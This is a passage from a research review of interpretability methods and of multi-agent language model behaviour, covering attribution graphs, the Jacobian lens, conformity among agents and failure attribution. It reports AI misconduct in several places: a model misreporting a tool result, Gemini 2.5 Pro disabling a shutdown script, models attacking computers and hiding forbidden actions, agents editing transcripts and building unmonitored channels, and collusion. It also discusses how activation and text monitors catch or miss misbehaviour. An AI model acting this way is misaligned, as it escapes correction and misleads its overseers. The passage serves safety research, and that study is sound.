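The natural language descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which showed "ends in 91" features active on the original problem and an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to the "ends in 91" features.

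The graph showed where the reported number in this transcript came from, but not why the response left out the discrepancy. That omission is what makes the behaviour worrying. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model wrote the wrong report. Based on these descriptions rather than the graph, the researchers think the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

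Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that other audits also start by using descriptions to generate hypotheses, then test them with more resource-intensive methods. This order suits circuit tracing fairly well. An auditor who already suspects that 491 came from the question has to examine only a few edges, instead of searching thousands of nodes for something interesting. But researchers who work this way will trace only what they have first noticed with a less reliable tool.

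### The Jacobian lens

Another recent method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in 2026 and applied it mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens estimates how a small change at an intermediate layer would affect what the model says, now or later, averaged over many situations. If $x_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the average effect on the final layer is

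$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts, and gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $\bar{J}_\ell$ and then convert the result into scores for each token in the vocabulary, just as the model does after its last layer:

$$\text{lens}(x_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar{J}_\ell\, x_\ell)\right)$$

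Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix. An attribution graph also uses derivatives, but only for one prompt, where a concept may affect the output in an unusual way. Averaging across prompts keeps the effects that recur.

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens's top words included "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the written output. In the last few layers, the lens instead showed the next piece of the copied sentence.

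The paper calls the representations that the lens can detect the J-space. An activation typically contains no more than about 25 of them at a meaningful strength, and together they account for less than 10% of its variance. To test whether this small part matters, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder, then swapped each part separately for another concept's. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 5%, and this fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

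Some of this is inevitable because the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's output, but the paper's other findings are less so. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" even when the response contained no sign of suspicion, and removing these representations could bring out hidden bad behaviour. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in one model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and "secretly" and "trick" in another.

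It is easy to read too much into the lens's list of words. "Trick" might refer to the model's own intention, to something in the user's message or to a magic show, and the lens doesn't show which earlier words or components put it there. It also can't show how the model uses the concept, because it replaces all the later layers with a single matrix. It covers only single-token concepts, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. A more serious problem for an inspector is that over 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, so a mechanism that never involves anything the model could put into words might not show up in the lens.

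Other researchers can test the method because it doesn't need a trained dictionary. Nanda's commentary, which Anthropic published, independently replicates some of the paper's findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. By October 2026, Anthropic had a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

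### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation into a readable form. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

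Sparse autoencoders had done badly on such tasks. In early 2025, the team tested a prediction that a classifier built from a few readable features would do better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The task was detecting harmful intent in prompts. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and a single feature wasn't enough to classify even the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did similarly poorly at removing knowledge from models.

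Nanda and colleagues also regret how they measured progress. Their dictionaries were getting better at reconstructing activations with a given number of active features, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for any purpose. They now think they would have learned more, and sooner, from practical tasks.

Other results are more favourable to dictionaries. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes trained on the strongest activation of each dictionary feature outperformed probes trained on raw activations, as did a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues. It also found that raw probes improved considerably when researchers added a task-specific prompt before reading the activations, especially with little training data or on unfamiliar inputs. The ranking evidently depends on how researchers build each probe and how much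 data they have. Nanda and colleagues consider dictionaries a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal or planning in advance. They think the method still deserves investment, but less than it was receiving.

The team's preference for simple methods also comes from cases in which those methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. To check whether this was an attempt at self-preservation, the team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team reached this conclusion without examining activations, but they needed the written reasoning to be informative.

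### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

By late 2026, Anthropic's researchers were less sure that written reasoning would stay informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

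One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the text that models write becomes less revealing, monitors that read activations will have to detect more of what text monitors miss.

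Investigators want to know why Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team has spent considerable time on these cases. Training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and developers also want to predict when that will happen.

Only the first of these reasons clearly favours quick, approximate methods over circuits. Explaining an incident and predicting how training will generalise are both causal questions, so an accurate circuit would help with either. Lindsey argues that the answers are needed soon, and a team that has to explain a recent incident will choose a tool that gives a rough answer quickly.

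Anthropic still studies components, and in May 2026 it published work showing that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour. The wider field also continues to study them. *Reverse engineering*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering, and Cammarata, at Goodfire, argues that its prospects are much better than most of the field believes.

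### The case for and against full reverse engineering

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for hurrying in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He described a race between people's understanding of AI models and the models' growing abilities, and set the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. Circuits were part of the recent progress that made him hopeful. But a deadline can also count against work on circuits, because detecting most problems doesn't require a full account of a model. And a method that needs ten years, even one certain to work, will arrive too late if powerful systems are a year or two away.

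In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the bottom-up approach is a mistake on any timetable. They compare large models to other complex systems, whose behaviour people can't usefully derive from their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict storms by following molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting instead with the representations that correspond to high-level concepts. The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fit this advice, since they used steering vectors and text descriptions, which both leave out the details of the computation.

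The comparison with weather is weaker than it seems, because training gives a network parts that serve a purpose, unlike the molecules in a storm. Researchers have also found some mechanisms in capable models that are compact enough to describe and test, such as the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines. Bottom-up analysis therefore works for some behaviours in large models. It is still unclear whether it works for diffuse ones, such as a tendency to deceive, where the complexity argument is most plausible.

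Leo Gao, who worked on both the GPT-4 dictionaries and OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two explanations of a model can predict the same behaviour in every test people can run. For example, an honest model and one that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave could pass the same tests, but knowing the mechanism could let researchers tell them apart. Gao also expects a real understanding of networks to carry over to future systems better than a collection of tricks tuned to present ones. The evidence that this understanding is attainable comes mainly from his small, weight-sparse models, which have clean circuits but are far less capable than commercial models.

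Nanda took a position between these in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that any interpretability method will give high confidence that a model is safe, and would use it as one of several layers of defence. Imperfect layers can be worth having together. Suppose a monitor that reads text catches 70% of serious misbehaviour and one that reads activations catches 40%. If their misses are independent, the two catch

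$$1 - 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.82$$

or 82%. If the second monitor catches only cases that the first one also catches, it adds nothing. Reading activations is therefore most valuable where text is least trustworthy, as with the agents that edited their own transcripts, and a method can be worth using there even if its accuracy is modest.

Nanda and colleagues take seriously the objection that their approach favours quick results over breakthroughs. They accept that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. But they argue that interpretability researchers already find undirected research attractive, so the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards practical problems. Their argument is about how to divide researchers' time, and it could be right even if full reverse engineering is possible.

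The practical failures of sparse autoencoders show that dictionary features often make worse classifiers than a direction trained for the purpose. A circuit, however, is meant to trace how a model reaches its answer. In the calculation with the rigged tool, a good probe might have detected that the model's answer conflicted with the tool's, but it would not have traced 491 back to the question. Evidence that circuits cannot scale therefore has to come from measurements of circuits, such as the higher reconstruction error in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, or the rapid growth in the number of neurons needed per token. Nanda and colleagues say that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, but that they can't rule out that it will work with more time and investment.

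## Experiments on group behaviour among language model agents

Laboratories mostly audit their models one at a time, but a group of models may behave in ways that no such audit would reveal. Researchers need to identify this group behaviour before looking for the mechanism behind it. They often call it emergent, but that word has several meanings. Here, it describes a property of a group that nobody could discover by studying any member alone.

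Whether a result is emergent is separate from whether it is surprising. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of agents tried to agree on a letter of the alphabet and consistently settled on "A". This would surprise anyone who expected all 26 letters to be equally likely, but it isn't emergent, because a single agent asked to pick a letter usually picks "A" too.

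### Shared conventions and collective bias

The agents in this study played a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters but didn't mention a wider group, so the agent had a reason to match its current partner but no reason to help everyone agree.

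Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one model, which chose from ten possible names. They tested three 70-billion-parameter Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the whole group came to use a single name, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

The researchers then reduced the list to two names, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each about half the time, but most of the groups had a clear preference:

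| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The evidence of collective bias is strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

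The last two columns come from a test of how stable the conventions were. Once a group had agreed on one name, the researchers introduced committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory.

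The bias comes from how agents respond to particular histories. If a Llama 3.1 agent plays M and then Q, and its partner picks the other name both times, the agent next picks M 85% of the time. If it plays Q and then M, and again fails to match both times, it next picks Q only 45% of the time. The two rates would be the same if the agent treated the names equally. This asymmetry gives M a small lead by the third encounter, and the lead grows because agents nearly always repeat a name that has just succeeded.

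Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply have learned from their training data how such games end. They described the game to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that all the models they asked interpreted the game as being played against one partner. If every agent had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would have stayed divided.

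The agents' knowledge of the game may help explain why they coordinate, but it doesn't explain why the Llama 3 groups chose M every time. The objection matters most to people who want to use these groups as models of human society. It matters less for explaining the groups themselves, because a tendency learned from training data is still a cause inside the model.

### Predicting a group from one member

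Whether the collective bias counts as emergent depends on what "studied alone" includes. A single agent shows no bias in its first choice, but it does when researchers put certain histories in its memory. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured one model's probability of choosing each of two names for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents.

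For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij \to k}\, x_i x_j \;-\; x_k$$

where $p_{ij \to k}$ is the chance that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after it meets an agent with memory $j$. The sum counts agents arriving in state $k$, and the last term counts agents leaving it. Chance plays no part in this equation, because in a large enough group the lucky streaks cancel out.

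*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether a consensus among models reflects reasoning, bias or random sampling. In the naming game, the answer depends on group size. Chance matters a great deal in small groups, but above a certain size, every run that reaches agreement settles on the same name. This size was as low as two agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another. Group size can also reverse a preference. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

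In principle, researchers could predict the behaviour of any group of language models this way. A model has the same probability of giving each response to a prompt whether the prompt comes from another model or an experimenter, so a complete table of its responses would determine what a group of copies does. With two names and a memory of five encounters, the table must cover 1,024 full memories, because each encounter has four possible outcomes. With ten names, it must cover 10 billion. For agents that write freely to one another, the table would be far too large to measure, so researchers have to guess which parts of the context matter.

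Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. The agents' decisions depended on more than the fraction of contacts who had shared. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared the post at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 out of 100 did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the fraction were wrong about how far posts would spread. When the researchers measured how one agent responded to both the number of sharing contacts and the total number of contacts, they could predict the spread, including the point at which a post takes over the network. This success was to be expected because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and those two numbers,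 so the measurement covered everything in the prompt.

The same approach can test whether a group effect is deference to a majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people facing a unanimous group went along with its wrong answer about 32% of the time. A model sees seven identical wrong answers before giving its own answer. The researchers wrote the seven participants' answers themselves, so any conformity is a trait of the single model.

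In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the agents held live conversations in which 80% of the group privately disagreed with the apparent consensus. Some prompts told the dissenters that others seemed supportive and that they should try to fit in. Without either instruction, agents from three of the eight models still conformed more than 83% of the time. The study concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction. However, removing the instructions only rules out obedience to them, and an agent that tends to defer to whatever its peers write would also conform without them.

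To tell the difference, researchers could record the live conversations and show them to new agents as fixed text. If the new agents conformed as often as the original ones, deference would explain each decision. The researchers could then use the measured rates to simulate entire conversations. If the simulations didn't match the live conversations, the agents would have to be responding to something the measurements left out, such as their own earlier statements.

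### Testing for synergy

Some researchers look for emergence in the group's behaviour instead of trying to predict it from one member. They use mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1, and the outcome is the exclusive-or of their bits, which is 1 if the bits differ:

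| Agent A | Agent B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A's bit is 0, the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true if it is 1. B's bit is just as useless alone, but the two bits together fix the outcome:

$$I(A;Y) = 0, \qquad I(B;Y) = 0, \qquad I(A,B;Y) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

where $Y$ is the outcome. Information that is available only from the parts together is called synergy. If both agents had instead written down the same bit and the outcome had been a copy of it, their information would have been redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcomes that matter.

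Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for this in a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another. One of Riedl's tests computes

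$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions add up to. The test can miss synergy when agents are redundant. If all ten carry the same 0.2 bits, the sum subtracts 2 bits although they have only 0.2 between them.

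Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. The first used plain instructions, the second gave each agent a persona, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. Average scores were above zero in all three. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant result at the 5% level when tested individually, so the evidence comes from a small tendency across many groups. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in the third condition, and even there, the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. Riedl attributes this to the agents all responding to the same feedback.

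The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl cautions that these measures are hard to separate from performance, and that the results come from a single task.

Synergy also doesn't show whether a group's behaviour reduces to individual traits. In the exclusive-or example, neither bit alone predicts the outcome, but anyone who knows the rule can explain it completely. The test measures what agents do at a given moment, whereas Flint and colleagues' table describes what an agent would do in any situation. A group could therefore have high synergy even if one member's table fully predicted its behaviour. Riedl notes that synergistic structure also arises in very simple systems.

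### Failures in working systems

Developers usually want to know something more basic, which is why their team of agents failed. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into 14 types. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset covers more than 1,600 runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three main categories, based on an analysis of over 200 runs:

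- **Specification (42%).** For example, an agent disobeys the task instructions, repeats a step or loses track of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents (37%).** An agent withholds information, ignores a colleague's input or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Verification (21%).** The agents stop too early, or they check the result badly or not at all.

Many of these failures, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, can also happen to a lone agent. Even the middle category, misalignment between agents, includes cases in which an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents, this category made up 32.3% of failures, and these contradictions accounted for 13.2 of those percentage points. *MASLab* (2025) examined one multi-agent method that had done unusually badly with a 14-billion-parameter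 model, and found that 57% of its errors on a set of maths problems came from output in the wrong format.

Giving the same task to one agent with the same tools and information would help separate the two kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which single agents under these conditions often matched or beat multi-agent systems at much lower cost. It also cites evidence that pressure to agree in debates can suppress a correct minority view. That failure requires a group, although each agent's tendency to defer may cause it.

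### Finding the agent and step responsible

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, which tests whether a language model can read the record of a failed run and identify the agent and the step responsible. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after correcting agent $i$'s action at step $t$ and adjusting the later steps accordingly. The action is a decisive error if

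$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They didn't rerun the systems, so they had to judge what correcting an error would have changed.

In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. One of the best results from 2026 comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, whose DuoTrace software learns what successful runs look like and passes the most unusual 20% of steps, with their immediate context, to a language model. Combined with an existing attribution method, it found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study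 of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked newer models directly. The table separates short runs from automatically generated systems and long runs from a hand-built one:

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly | 48.4% | 18.3% | 36.2% | 12.1% |
| DuoTrace with an attribution method | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |
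| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Both approaches have improved greatly, but on long runs they still miss the step about two-thirds of the time. The small differences between the 2026 results mean little, because Zheng and colleagues' scores for long runs appear to come from only 28 cases, so one case changes a score by 3.6 percentage points.

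High scores on newer benchmarks need even more caution. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting errors into successful runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore identified the error 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% by reading the whole run. Models trained on these labels scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always choosing the last step.

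Who&When also can't represent a failure with two causes. Suppose one agent misreads a date and a second agent, whose job is to check dates, approves it. The system fails because both made mistakes, but the benchmark labels only the first agent as responsible. A method could therefore score perfectly without explaining how errors combine, which is the part of the failure that most needs a group-level explanation.

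### Kinds of risk

These failures matter more when agents can do serious harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the dangers into three kinds. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when all the agents in Riedl's game correct an error at once and overshoot. Conflict is when agents with different goals harm one another. Collusion is when agents cooperate in ways that people don't want. One of the report's case studies is collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market.

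Most of the experiments above concern coordination, so they offer little evidence about conflict or collusion. Tests of single agents could easily miss collusion. A pricing agent that raises its price only after a competitor does would look harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. To detect this behaviour, an experimenter would have to script a competitor that responds to the agent, and work out which response would reveal it.

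Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because nobody controls the conditions. Baumann and Starnini point to social media platforms populated by agents and to cybersecurity incidents caused by swarms of them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 agent failures in commercial use, including endless loops and exhausted budgets, both of which can happen to a lone agent. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether a single copy in the same situation would have done the same without the others.

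## Attempts to look inside several interacting models

A circuit-level account of a group of models has to connect a cause inside one model to an action by another. Suppose agent A misreads a configuration file and reports that a live database is an unused test copy. Agent B, which plans the work, trusts the report and tells agent C to delete the database to free up disk space, and C does.

### What the account would need

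The chain has five links:

1. **Inside A.** The file's tokens activate a "test database" feature, which leads A to write "unused test copy".
2. **Text.** A's summary goes to B.
3. **Inside B.** Attention heads carry the claim from the summary to the point where B writes its plan.
4. **Text.** B's instruction goes to C.
5. **Inside C.** The instruction leads C to write the delete command.

Attribution graphs could in principle cover the links inside the models, but each graph stops at sampled tokens. To join the links, researchers would have to change something in A and see what C does. If $f$ is the setting they give A's feature, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two messages, then

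$$P(\text{delete} \mid do(f)) = \sum_{m_A} \sum_{m_B} P(m_A \mid do(f))\; P(m_B \mid m_A)\; P(\text{delete} \mid m_B)$$

where $do(f)$ means that the researchers set the feature themselves instead of just observing it. Each factor describes one model, and the messages connect them. There are far too many possible messages to add up, so researchers would estimate the result by running the agents many times.

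In half of the runs, the agents would work as usual. In the other half, researchers would replace the feature's activation with its value from a run in which A reads the file correctly, then let all three agents continue. If C deleted the database in 80 of 100 normal runs and 20 of 100 patched ones, that would show that A's feature affects what C does. Sampling error aside, at most 20 of the 80 deletions would still have happened with the patch, so the feature was necessary for at least 60 of them. Researchers should also patch random features in A, because a patch that merely garbles the summary might prevent the deletion too.

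The result wouldn't show how the influence reached C. To check whether it went through the summary, researchers could patch A but give B the original, mistaken summary. If C again deletes the database in 80% of runs, the summary accounts for the effect. If not, A must be influencing the others by another route, such as a shared file. Such routes can be hard to spot. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in the Hugging Face break-in exploited a flaw in a package manager to build channels that nobody was monitoring. To test the link inside B, researchers could stop its attention heads from reading the sentence about the database and see whether B still recommends removing the database.

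### Difficulties that groups add

Some difficulties depend on which models take part. If A, B and C are different models, researchers have to match features between their dictionaries to find out, for example, whether A's "test database" feature corresponds to anything in C. If B is a commercial model with closed weights, researchers can't look inside it. They could still patch A and count C's deletions, but they couldn't explain B's part. Neither problem arises if all the agents are copies of one open model.

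Three others remain even then:

- **The number of channels.** The number of pairs that might communicate grows as $n(n-1)/2$, like the connections between components inside a model, and each pair may exchange many messages.
- **Feedback and memory.** If B asks A to double-check, A's second answer depends on B's question, which depends on A's first answer. Researchers can remove the circle by treating each agent at each turn as a separate node, but ten agents over 50 turns then make 500 nodes, each with many tokens to explain. Saved memories add links between distant turns.
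- **Properties with no single location.** The misreading starts in A, but a shared convention like those in the naming game may not start in any one agent.

### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have published a full circuit that runs from one agent to another. *CockpitHAT* (2026) traces dependencies between agents in vehicle cockpits, but the nodes of its graph are entries in the message log. In the database example, such a graph could link C's command to A's summary, but not to a feature inside A.

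*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025), a research agenda that reports no experiments, has already proposed studying groups of models at three levels: the individual agents, their interactions and the system as a whole. For each kind of failure, researchers would write a "mechanism card" containing the components responsible, the way information passes between agents, testable predictions and recommended points of intervention. One diagram shows a hypothetical case in which an attention head copies a harmful word from another agent's message and a steering vector corrects it.

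### Inside an agent that gives in to its peers

Most of the experiments since then cover only the third link, in which one agent reads another's message and changes its answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently. They added arguments for a wrong answer, which three other models had written in advance, and Llama abandoned the right answer 76% of the time. Much of the effect came from a closing sentence saying that all three models agreed. Without this sentence and the models' names, the rate was 36%. Restoring only the sentence raised it to 81%.

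To find where this pressure acts, the researchers replaced the residual stream just before the answer with its value from a run without the peers. At layer 12 this had no effect, presumably because later layers could still attend to the peers' arguments. From layer 18 onwards it restored 97% of the lost probability of the right answer, so nearly all of the influence must arrive by then. Attention carried the influence, and the MLP layers made no detectable difference. The researchers also reset the 100 dictionary features that had changed most to their normal averages. The probability of the peers' answer fell by 22 percentage points, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5 points, so these features are at best part of the mechanism.

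*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied live debates among three copies of the same model, repeating the experiment with three open models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. The researchers took cases in which an agent changed its answer, then made it answer before it had written any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65% of the cases from debates, compared with 22% in the control condition. The reasoning that an agent sends to its peers may therefore justify a decision it has already made, so the messages may not show why it changed its answer.

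The researchers also blocked attention to messages from peers that disagreed. This removed the messages' entire measured effect in Llama 3.1 8B and a Gemma 4 model, but only 80% of it in Qwen3.5-9B. Three-quarters of Qwen's layers carry a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention, and the researchers couldn't block that summary in the same way. In a model like this, a trace that followed only attention would miss part of the messages' influence.

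Debate also made the agents' errors less independent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, then three agents are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left them worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition. It is plausible that reading peers' messages causes this loss through the attention routes above, but Batra and colleagues didn't run long debates with those routes blocked. They also changed only the text of a message or how the receiver processed it, never the activations of the agent that wrote it, even though that agent was a copy of the same open model.

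An agent that gives in to its peers may still represent the view it has abandoned. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this using questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer. When an agent adopted it, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to check whether the original intermediate step ("Spain") was among the top 100 tokens in chosen layers. They then subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity of the same kind. The difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for a Gemma 4 model and 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer, the difference was between 0.25 and 0.43 for all four models. Hiding that answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%.

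To see whether this leftover information could still affect the answer, they added the direction for the original step to the agent's activations. At the best strength, this brought back the original answer in 41% of Qwen3.5-4B cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated entity's direction. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Reading the hidden views didn't improve group decisions much. In all four models, votes based on the lens in live debates were less accurate after the first round than the agents' stated votes.

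*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that internal signals could filter out harmful conformity. A change of answer is harmful if the original answer was right and helpful if it was wrong. To block only the harmful changes, a filter must distinguish right original answers from wrong ones, so it is limited by how well the model's internal signals separate the two. Across six model families, the best signals ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering the models along a direction for correctness changed how often they conformed, but it affected harmful and helpful changes almost equally. The peers in these tests supplied only votes, sometimes with their confidence. Evidence from a peer could help an agent identify the right answer, and Hu recommends adding information before the agent revises its answer.

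### Comparing activations across agents

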